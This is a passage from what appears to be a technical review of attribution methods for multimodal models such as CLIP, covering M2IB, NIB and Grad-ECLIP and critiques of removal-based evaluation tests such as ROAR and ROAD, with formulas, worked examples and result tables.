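| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.43 |

As λ approaches 1, the noise vanishes and the information penalty grows without limit, so the mask never opens completely. Activations of −2 and 2 incur the same penalty. An activation of 0 still incurs 1.81 nats at λ = 0.9 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), because knowing that a feature is close to zero is also information.

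The first term measures how well the masked image predicts the caption's embedding. Wang and colleagues assume that the caption's embedding e follows a normal distribution centred on g(Z), the embedding that the rest of the network computes from the masked features. The log-probability of e is then −½|e − g(Z)|² plus a constant. Both embeddings have length 1, so the squared term equals their cosine similarity minus 1. For example, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a squared distance of 0.08 and a cosine similarity of 0.96, so both expressions equal −0.04.

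Constants do not affect the choice of mask, so the method ends up maximising a simple quantity, averaged over the noise:

cos(e, g(Z)) − β · cost

In the example in the table, opening the mask from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.61 nats. With β = 0.1, this improves the objective only if it raises the cosine similarity by more than 0.26. With β = 0.01, a rise of 0.026 is enough. The map therefore depends on β, the weight on information, as well as on the model.

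### How M2IB was scored

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 pairs of web images and captions from Conceptual Captions and 500 pairs of chest X-rays and descriptions of radiologists' findings from MS-CXR. They used a standard CLIP model for the web images and a version adapted to radiology for the X-rays.

Three of their four tests need no annotations or class labels. Confidence drop and confidence increase both compare the cosine similarity of the original pair, o, with the similarity after removing low-scoring features, s. To remove these features, the researchers multiply each image by its attribution map and keep only the higher-scoring half of each text's tokens.

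confidence drop = average of max(0, o − s)

confidence increase = share of pairs in which s is greater than o

If two pairs both start at 0.30, and one ends at 0.28 and the other at 0.33, the average drop is 0.01, or 1%, and the increase is 50% because one of the two rose. A good map should give a low drop and a high increase.

The third test, ROAR+, extends the remove-and-retrain test. The researchers replace the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels, or half of the tokens, with uninformative values and continue training CLIP on the damaged image-caption pairs. The score is the percentage by which CLIP's loss on undamaged pairs is higher than it would be after training on undamaged data. If the loss is 2.0 after normal training and 2.2 after training on damaged pairs, the score is 10%. A high score suggests that the map found features useful for training. The loss uses each image's own caption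 as the correct match, so the test needs pairs but no class labels.

The fourth test does use annotations. It measures how far the map overlaps with boxes that mark the findings in the X-rays.

| Test | M2IB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Web images, drop (lower is better) | 1.11% | 1.12% (RISE) |
| Web images, increase | 41.55% | 37.41% (attention relevance) |
| Web images, ROAR+ | 10.59% | 7.66% (attention relevance) |
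| Captions, drop (lower is better) | 1.06% | 1.06% (attention relevance) |
| Captions, increase | 38.55% | 46.87% (Kernel SHAP) |
| Captions, ROAR+ | 60.41% | 53.57% (attention relevance) |
| X-rays, drop (lower is better) | 0.55% | 0.81% (plain gradient) |
| X-rays, increase | 45.92% | 35.08% (plain gradient) |
| X-rays, ROAR+ | 38.70% | 25.46% (plain gradient) |
| X-rays, overlap with boxes | 22.59% | 21.65% (attention relevance) |
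| X-ray text, drop (lower is better) | 2.28% | 1.16% (RISE) |
| X-ray text, increase | 35.48% | 57.20% (RISE) |
| X-ray text, ROAR+ | 16.31% | 15.79% (plain gradient) |

The "attention relevance" method accumulates relevance across a transformer's attention layers. M2IB had the best result in nine of the thirteen rows and tied in one. Its lead was clearest on X-ray images, except in the comparison with boxes, where it led by less than one percentage point and the plain gradient reached 21.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap with the boxes is low because the maps follow the shape of a finding, which a rectangle does not, and because the model may have learned only a rough connection between X-rays and text.

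On X-ray text, RISE's drop was about half of M2IB's, and its increase was far higher. The researchers explain that a perturbation method can try nearly every combination of words when the text is short. They gave RISE 256 masks per text, which is the number of ways to keep or remove eight words. Images take more computation because RISE needed 2,048 masks for them. RISE took 7.8 seconds to process a whole image-text pair, compared with 1.2 seconds for M2IB.

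The confidence tests also suit M2IB, because it searches for a mask that keeps cosine similarity high, which is what the tests measure. ROAR+ is less directly tied to what M2IB optimises, but Wang and colleagues used it to choose M2IB's settings. They tried 27 combinations of layer, β and noise scale on separate pairs. For web images, the ROAR+ score ranged from 5.63% to 12.72%, so a poor choice could have put M2IB below the 7.66% that attention relevance reached in the main comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the maps are sensitive to these settings.

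One reason is that the noise scale directly affects the penalty. With σ² = 0.01, the smallest value tested, the formula gives 1.81 nats for a feature with a fully closed mask, although pure noise reveals nothing about the image. The penalty is still a valid upper limit on the information, but a loose one, and its size no longer has a simple meaning.

*Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic) later added an attention component that lets each modality influence the other's embedding. In the paper's tests, this raised the overlap with the X-ray boxes from 23.04% to 25.21%, but RISE still had better confidence scores on X-ray text. The maps are also harder to interpret, because CLIP contains no such component. The method adjusts the component while fitting the mask, so the maps describe CLIP and the component together.

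### Beyond images and text

The derivation requires only that both inputs have embeddings in the same space, so they need not be an image and a text. Wang and colleagues therefore also applied M2IB to ImageBind, a model that places six modalities in one space: images, text, audio, depth, heat and motion. They show, for instance, which parts of an image and which words of a text match a sound.

These are selected pictures without measurements, so they show that the method runs on other modalities but give little evidence of its accuracy. They also show why the approach is appealing. Few people could annotate which moments of a motion-sensor recording correspond to a video, and a paired input provides a target without human annotation.

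### Removing the noise

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise several aspects of M2IB. Its noise makes the map vary between runs, and its results depend on β. Its scores cannot be negative, so a feature that counts against the caption looks the same as one that has no effect. In one of their examples, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the text was about a dog.

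Their alternative, the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), uses a single λ for all the hidden features z:

Z = λz + ε

Here ε has mean 0 and variance σ². The method lowers λ from 1 to 0, as if slowly closing a valve, and credits each feature with its share of what the model loses on the way. Zhu and colleagues then let σ go to zero, which removes the randomness and leaves Z = λz. The score of place i in the image is:

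scoreᵢ = Σ_c z_ic · ∫₀¹ ∂F(λz)/∂z_ic dλ

The sum runs over the features c at that place. The derivation starts with F as the mutual information with the target, but in practice F is the cosine similarity with the caption's embedding.

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, with the hidden features as the input, zero as the baseline and cosine similarity as the target output. The variable λ replaces the α in the original.

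NIB therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of Integrated Gradients. Its scores can be negative, do not vary between runs, and add up to the difference between F at z and F at zero. But setting every hidden feature to zero is a choice of baseline, and no one knows whether it represents the absence of an image. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about complete and linear methods is also a reason not to use such scores to predict what a change in a hidden feature would do.

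Zhu and colleagues compared NIB with seven other methods on Conceptual Captions, ImageNet and Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. They report average improvements of 9% for images and 58.83% for text, and a 63.95% gain in speed. The largest differences were in the confidence drop for text:

| Dataset | M2IB | RISE | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.71% | 0.80% | 0.27% |
| ImageNet | 2.60% | 0.99% | 0.42% |
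| Flickr8k | 2.08% | 0.89% | 0.46% |

The gains on images were small. NIB's drop on Conceptual Captions was 0.94%, compared with 1.12% for M2IB, and this ranking depends on the β chosen for M2IB. RISE had a slightly higher confidence increase on ImageNet images (54.0% versus 53.1%).

NIB has no β to tune, but its results still depend on other settings. Computing it at the fifth layer instead of the ninth lowered the confidence increase for ImageNet text from 56.1% to 19.9%. Using more steps to approximate the integral should bring the result closer to the formula, but going from 5 to 20 steps increased the confidence drop for text on all three datasets, including from 0.38% to 0.83% on Flickr8k. Either the confidence drop is a poor measure of what the formula is meant to capture, or the method's success on text depends partly on approximating the formula crudely.

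### What is left of the mutual information

In *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) write that NIB's total importance provably equals the mutual information lost as the bottleneck closes. This does not hold for the method people actually run. If it did, it would be valuable because the scores would have an absolute meaning.

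The first difficulty is the missing noise. While σ is above zero, lowering λ really does reduce the information that passes, because the noise drowns more of the signal. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on this information, λ²|z|²/(2σ²). For a single feature with an activation of 2, the limit behaves as follows:

| Noise scale σ | Limit at λ = 0.5 | Limit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 2 nats |
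| 0.1 | 50 nats | 200 nats |
| 0.01 | 5,000 nats | 20,000 nats |

As σ shrinks, both bounds grow towards infinity and no longer constrain anything. In their proof for this case, Zhu and colleagues say that the difference between the two bounds shrinks to zero, but that happens only if the two values of λ approach each other. Their theorem concerns two different values of λ, for which the difference also grows to infinity.

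Reducing λ does not reduce the actual information either. Without noise, anyone who knows λ can divide λz by λ and recover z exactly, so a feature at a tenth of its strength reveals as much about the image as it does at full strength. The information disappears only when λ reaches zero. Transformers such as CLIP do a similar division when they rescale their features to a standard size before each layer processes them. Wen and colleagues themselves note that the mutual information between an input and a representation can be infinite when an encoder adds no noise.

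The other difficulty is that NIB uses cosine similarity as the function F, and its scores add up to the change in F. If the similarity is 0.30 with the image's features in place and 0.10 with all of them set to zero, the scores add up to 0.20, which is a difference in similarity, not a number of bits.

M2IB uses cosine similarity too. It also fits each mask to a single pair, whereas mutual information describes a whole population of pairs. Suppose every photograph in a collection has the caption "a photo". The caption gives no information about which photograph it belongs to, so the mutual information is zero. CLIP may still give the caption a fairly high similarity score with each photograph, and M2IB would produce a map for every one.

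A defender of the information-theoretic reading can point to how these models learn. CLIP's training rewards it for matching each image with its own caption among many others. Wen and colleagues cite a proof that the best possible similarity function for this task is the pointwise mutual information:

log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The average of this quantity over all pairs is the mutual information. In the earlier example, where photographs and captions agree about bears in 90% of pairs, it is 0.85 bits for a bear photograph with a bear caption and −2.32 bits for a mismatch. If a model were perfectly trained, the similarity of a single pair could therefore be interpreted in bits.

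This argument supports using similarity as a target, but it does not justify NIB's total. The survey notes that embeddings of limited size generally cannot represent the ideal function exactly. The proof also applies to complete images and captions, not to images whose hidden features have been shrunk towards zero. M2IB keeps more of the original theory because it keeps the noise, so its compression term is still an upper bound on information. NIB's formula was derived from information theory, but Integrated Gradients explains what it computes.

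### Whether gradient methods need labels that M2IB avoids

M2IB does explain a pair without a class label, but the claimed contrast with other methods is doubtful. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, Kernel SHAP and RISE on the same unlabelled pairs. Grad-CAM's usual confidence score is the probability of a class, so without labels they used the cosine similarity with the other modality instead. None of these methods needs any other change to work without labels.

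The choice of target is separate from the choice of method:

| How the method works | With a class score | With similarity to a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise inside the network | Schulz and colleagues' bottleneck | M2IB |
| Gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | NIB |
| Gradients at one layer | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM on CLIP, Grad-ECLIP |
| Random masks | RISE | RISE on CLIP |

In every row, the last column drops the class label that appears in the middle column. Lin and colleagues had already done the same in 2022, when they used a caption in place of COCOA's comparison images.

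The claim has nevertheless spread. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, write that most methods for a single modality require "downstream task labels or internal gradients". M2IB has no advantage on the second requirement, since it inserts noise into a hidden layer and uses gradients to fit its mask. RISE needs neither labels nor gradients. Zhu and colleagues say it is infeasible to adapt certain gradient methods to multimodal tasks by changing their loss functions, yet their own comparison on CLIP includes one of those methods, MFABA.

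Evidence is mixed for the weaker claim that gradient methods run on such models but explain them badly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Conceptual Captions, the confidence drop for images was above 10% for the plain gradient and about 1% for M2IB. But Wang and colleagues had measured a drop of only 1.99% for the plain gradient on the same dataset with a CLIP model of the same size, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the method.

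Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, provide a more direct counterexample, a gradient method designed for CLIP. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, and a special summary token collects information from them through attention. For patch i, Grad-ECLIP computes:

scoreᵢ = ReLU( sᵢ · Σ_c w_c v_ic )

The numbers v_ic are the values that patch i contributes to the summary token. The weight w_c is the gradient of the image-text similarity with respect to the c-th number the token receives, so it measures how much that number affects the match. The factor sᵢ measures the patch's relevance to the token from 0 to 1. If the weights are (0.5, −0.1), a patch that contributes (2, 0) with a relevance of 1 scores 1, and a patch that contributes (1, 3) with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.1. The same calculation works for the words of the caption.

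The formula uses a caption rather than a class. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to an ordinary image classifier by replacing the similarity with a class score, which again shows that the target can be changed.

Grad-ECLIP and M2IB were compared on ImageNet by deleting or inserting pixels in order of importance and tracking how often CLIP chose the right class. With the name of the true class as the caption, Grad-ECLIP had a deletion score of 0.246 and M2IB had 0.363 (lower is better). Their insertion scores were 0.384 and 0.335 (higher is better). When the caption named the class that CLIP had predicted, Grad-ECLIP's deletion and insertion scores were almost as good, at 0.254 and 0.367. The maps can be made without class labels, which are needed only for this test. Grad-ECLIP was also much faster, taking 0.017 seconds per image compared with 0.578 for M2IB.

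In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would match more strongly with an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% with Grad-ECLIP's maps. Everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Grad-ECLIP has two weaknesses of its own, neither of which involves labels. During the calculation, it replaces the attention layer's several parallel heads with one, so its maps describe a slightly different model from the one in use. It also relies on a nearly direct connection between the last attention layer and the embedding, which models that mix image and text in later layers do not have.

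*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as not applicable to models like CLIP, because the similarity arises from interactions between the features of two inputs. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the similarity is an ordinary function of the image when the caption is fixed. But the resulting image scores don't show which word each patch matched. Suppose a dog patch adds 0.2 to the similarity by matching the word "dog", and a ball patch adds 0.1 by matching "ball". If the model had confused the two, so that the dog patch matched "ball" and the ball patch matched "dog" with the same strengths, the image scores would still be 0.2 and 0.1.

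M2IB has the same limitation because it fits the image's mask to the embedding of the whole caption. Showing which word goes with which patch requires a score for every word-patch pair. Integrated Jacobians provides these scores by extending Integrated Gradients to two inputs. It also uses only the similarity, so it needs no class label.

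## Whether removing features measures what the model relies on

Much of the evidence for attribution without labels comes from removal tests, including three of the four tests that Wang and colleagues ran on M2IB. These tests are meant to measure how much a feature matters to the model, which is the sense of ground truth at issue here. Their defenders say that if removing a feature lowers the output, the model was relying on that feature. Critics reply that the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

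Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this second effect can be. They took a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it.

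### What a fall in the output means

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede the defenders' best point, that for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall by changing the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

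Their own objection is that people expect the score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the network's random initial weights.

For example, they imagine a classifier that judges whether single words are positive or negative, and a test that removes a word by replacing it with a special mask token. The model receives the same token whichever word is removed, and that token never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask 0.90 and the other 0.30. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.05 in the first model and by 0.65 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

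Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every training example that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Each copy inherits the original's class label, so the method needs a labelled training set but no further annotations. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also made it matter much less what replaced the missing words. In ordinary models, replacing words with zeros could lower accuracy by 10 points more than replacing them with the mask token.

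Explanations often scored worse on the new models. On a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, the best method's comprehensiveness fell from 72.8 to 47.8. The ranking of the methods could also change. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction, scored better than LIME on sufficiency for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, lower is better) but worse for the new ones (31.0 against 27.1).

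Hase and colleagues conclude that unnatural inputs inflate the usual scores, because if a model wasn't trained on texts with missing words, it is easy to find words whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. But training on texts with many words missing also teaches a model to use whatever evidence remains, so losing the highlighted words might affect it less even if unnatural inputs had never been a problem. Such training also doesn't help someone who must explain a model already in use, since retraining it produces a different model.

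### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues accept that cost and train a new model for every test. Their remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and their class labels.
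4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains a fall in accuracy. But the test needs class labels for the whole training set. It also takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and fraction of pixels removed.

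The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one they explained. Suppose two features always carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives that feature all the credit, so ROAR removes it and trains a new model. The new model learns from the second feature, its accuracy stays high, and the correct attribution fails the test. They answer that removing several different shares of the pixels would reveal a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is gone. Such a drop would show that the data contain duplicate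 features, but not which one the original model used.

The same gap affects their main argument for retraining. They made data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, removing the 12 uninformative features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until informative features were removed.

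However, their formula also adds noise from a shared source to all 16 features in fixed proportions. A linear model fitted to these data will generally use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The early fall in accuracy therefore reflected the model's real reliance on those 12 features. The retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

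*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can also do well on ROAR without describing the model at all. In a simplified version of the paper's example, x₁ and x₂ are independent coin tosses and the label is x₁. If a badly trained model relies on x₂, a faithful map ranks x₂ first, so ROAR removes x₂, and a new model can still predict the label perfectly from x₁. A map that ranks x₁ first regardless of the model gets a better score, because removing x₁ leaves the new model guessing.

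### Informative pixels with negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that ROAR's poor ratings of attribution methods are partly due to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first and those with negative scores last. In one image labelled "kite", Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to parts of the object. These parts remain after 90% of the pixels are removed, and a new network can learn to recognise the object from them.

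A feature can raise a class's score and still receive a negative attribution, because the class probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose two classes both start with a score of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. A feature that adds 0.5 to the first score and 2 to the second reduces the first class's probability to 18%.

Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the test. They keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and count high accuracy as success. Instead of retraining the whole network, they briefly adjust only the final layer, using 10% of the labelled training images. This is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original network unchanged. A second test removes the pixels with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and should produce low accuracy. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better and random scores should give about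 zero.

| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to do well on theoretical grounds, so they treat its success in their smaller experiments as support for the new tests. This is partly circular, because the tests are meant to establish how good attribution methods are. The tests also define a missing pixel by the same baseline as Integrated Gradients, which gives that method an advantage.

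The last row is more informative because it contradicts the expectation. On SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients was barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions between features may be the cause. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients scores both features 0, although changing either one alone would change the output.

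Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, but this hardly distinguished between the attribution methods. Another risk of keeping pixels is that if they trace the outline of a dog, for example, a new network can recognise the outline whatever the pixels contain.

### When the shape of the gap reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use information theory to separate the content of the remaining pixels from the shape of the removed region. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image after something has filled the gaps. Then:

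I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is how much the altered image reveals about the class, which limits the accuracy of any retrained network. The term I(C; x′ | M) on the right is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is what the mask reveals by itself. The subtracted term, I(C; M | x′), is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. It is large only if the gaps are hard to locate in the image.

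Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a perfect attribution removes exactly the object. The remaining background has no information about the side, so the pixel content contributes 0 bits. The mask's position gives the side, so the mask contributes 1 bit. If the filling is plain grey, the gap is visible, so the subtracted term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. A new network can then be right every time by finding the grey patch, and the perfect attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score. With an undetectable filling, the subtracted term would be 1 bit and the total would correctly be 0.

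The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without pixel values, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, while a network trained on the full images reached 85%.

They hide the gaps by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal neighbours has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal neighbours 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled pixels by their smoothness.

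Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first, with and without retraining the model. The table shows the rank correlations between these versions of the test, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
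| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with the fixed colour, a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods if the important pixels were removed first, but ranked best if the unimportant ones were. A mask whose shape reveals the image's class would have this effect, because it keeps accuracy high in both cases. The same leak may have raised scores in Cai and colleagues' tests that keep the top pixels.

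Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the ranking once the gaps were hidden. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. ROAD doesn't need a labelled training set, only labels for the test images on which it measures accuracy.

Versions of a test can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Song and colleagues found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They blurred attribution maps with a simple filter that had no access to the image or the model, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

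Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it can make existing information more usable, for instance by averaging out noise, so these results alone do not prove that the tests are wrong. A simpler experiment provides stronger evidence against the tests. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle, though neither choice used any knowledge of the model. ROAR evidently gives better scores for removing compact shapes. This may help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to remove whole objects.

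Cai and colleagues object to ROAD for another reason. Many attribution methods define importance relative to a baseline, so a test that replaces removed features with anything other than that baseline measures a different quantity. Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), for example, regenerates the input instead of retraining the model, and deletes an equal amount of randomly chosen content to check for leakage.

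### When an explanation encodes the class

The choice of features can also reveal the class when the attribution method is given the class in advance. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It can affect any method that explains a chosen class, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

Suppose a patient's notes contain one finding that suggests a return to hospital and one equally strong finding that suggests the opposite. The best estimate of the probability of return is 50% from the full notes, 80% from the first finding alone and 20% from the second alone. A method with access to the label selects the first finding if the patient returned and the second if not, so the true outcome gets a probability of 80% in both cases. One finding therefore seems to predict better than the full notes, but only because the method used the label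 to select it.

The selected finding may correctly identify what supports this class, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fair summary of the evidence. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a discharge summary says the patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent risk of readmission from 55% to 80%.

Jethani and colleagues prove that explaining the predicted class instead of the true one prevents the true label from leaking on average. This kind of explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. If a model predicts a 52% risk of death for a patient, a doctor who reads only the passages that support this prediction may miss facts that point the other way.

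Their alternative, SHAP-KL, credits a feature for bringing the probabilities of all the classes, rather than one chosen class, closer to their values for the full input. In the example with two findings, either finding alone moves the estimate away from 50%, so a faithful summary must include both.

Researchers have compared attribution methods by training a separate evaluation model on inputs with randomly chosen features missing. The model learns to handle missing features, and because they are chosen at random, the pattern of gaps carries no information about the class. The researchers can then use this one model to test every attribution method. They show it the top-scoring features of each input, gradually add more, and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class.

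This requires class labels to train the evaluation model and to score it on held-out examples, but no annotations. Hase and colleagues had already objected that in this kind of test, a separate evaluation model may not use the same features as the model being explained.

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on heart recordings, eye scans and hospital discharge summaries. When the methods were given the true class, the evaluation model did better for many of them on a subset of the features than on the full input, which is the sign of leakage. With SHAP-KL and a faster version of it, the model rarely did better than on the full input, and then only slightly.

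When the other methods used the predicted class, methods that consider all the classes had a less consistent advantage. They scored best on the heart recordings and eye scans, but LIME and a variant of SHAP scored best on the discharge summaries. On the heart recordings, the best method led Grad-CAM by only 0.001 (−0.068 against −0.069).

### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests for text use each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it, rather than choosing a fixed set of top-scoring words. They replace the embeddings of the words they don't keep with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give generally high scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, a method called Value Zeroing kept 8 words on average and scored 0.032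 for sufficiency. Random attributions kept 80 words and scored 0.132, higher than every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. Scores of 0.64 and 0.16 keep 40% of the words on average. If the target is 60%, α is 0.5 and the scores become 0.8 and 0.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%. They measure the change in the model's probabilities for the next word, so the calculation itself needs no class labels or annotations.

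With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both language models tested, Llama and Mistral. But for comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

The correction equalises the expected number of words but not necessarily the information they carry, since "the" reveals less about a film than "superb". It also leaves the original problem unsolved, since Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeros in place of some words may still be unlike natural text.

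### Training the model on the alterations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input that the model's training included or prepared it for. The paper calls such a set of changes a "training-supported intervention family". By this standard, replacing words with zeros or random words is not a valid test of faithfulness in an ordinary language model.

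Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition for masked words because its training hides a random share of the words in a text, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The hidden words serve as the correct answers, so this part of the training needs no human labels. A word's importance is then how much the output's score falls when the mask token replaces it. The model also uses labelled concepts, but for a different kind of explanation.

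Training a model to handle missing features removes the main objection to the test, but only for models whose developers planned for it or are willing to train them further. Even in these models, scores from removing one feature at a time can fail to predict the effect of removing several, because some features can substitute for each other. For example, in the model max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so each scores 0, yet removing both lowers the output by 1.

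### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure how much harm unnatural inputs do by planting a feature that models are certain to use, as Zhou and colleagues did with watermarks. They would train half the models on ordinary inputs alone and the other half on both ordinary inputs and inputs with random parts missing. Each kind would need several training runs to show the effect of random initial weights.

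The researchers would then construct attributions of known quality by starting with a correct one and moving more and more of its scores to the wrong places. The removed regions should all have the same size and shape, and their positions should not depend on the class, so that they don't reveal the class to the model. If removal tests were equally likely to rank these attributions correctly for both kinds of model, the defenders would be right that unfamiliar inputs have little effect on the tests. If the tests succeeded only for models trained with missing parts, the critics would be right, and removal scores for ordinary models would be unreliable.

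A further measurement could show why a removal test failed. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks whether a network's output on an altered image still depends on the internal features that supported its original prediction, by disturbing those features. If an ordinary model's output no longer depended on them, the removal test would measure a different computation from the one that produced the prediction. The experiment would need class labels to train the models, but no annotations.

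## Whether scores without labels rank attribution methods correctly

Researchers use removal tests and similar scores mainly to decide which attribution method is most faithful. Unfamiliar inputs are only one reason the resulting ranking could be wrong. Researchers can check the ranking against those from other label-free scores, planted importance, and how much the maps help people. Of these, only planted importance is ground truth, meaning a feature's known importance to the model.

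### Three scores with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. Their proof uses a model with four features, each equal to 1 and removed by setting it to 0. The output is 20 with all four features present, and removing just one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The output is 1 when only the first and second features remain, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth.

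They score three attributions of this output, taking the two top-ranked features of each as its rationale. They measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
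| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

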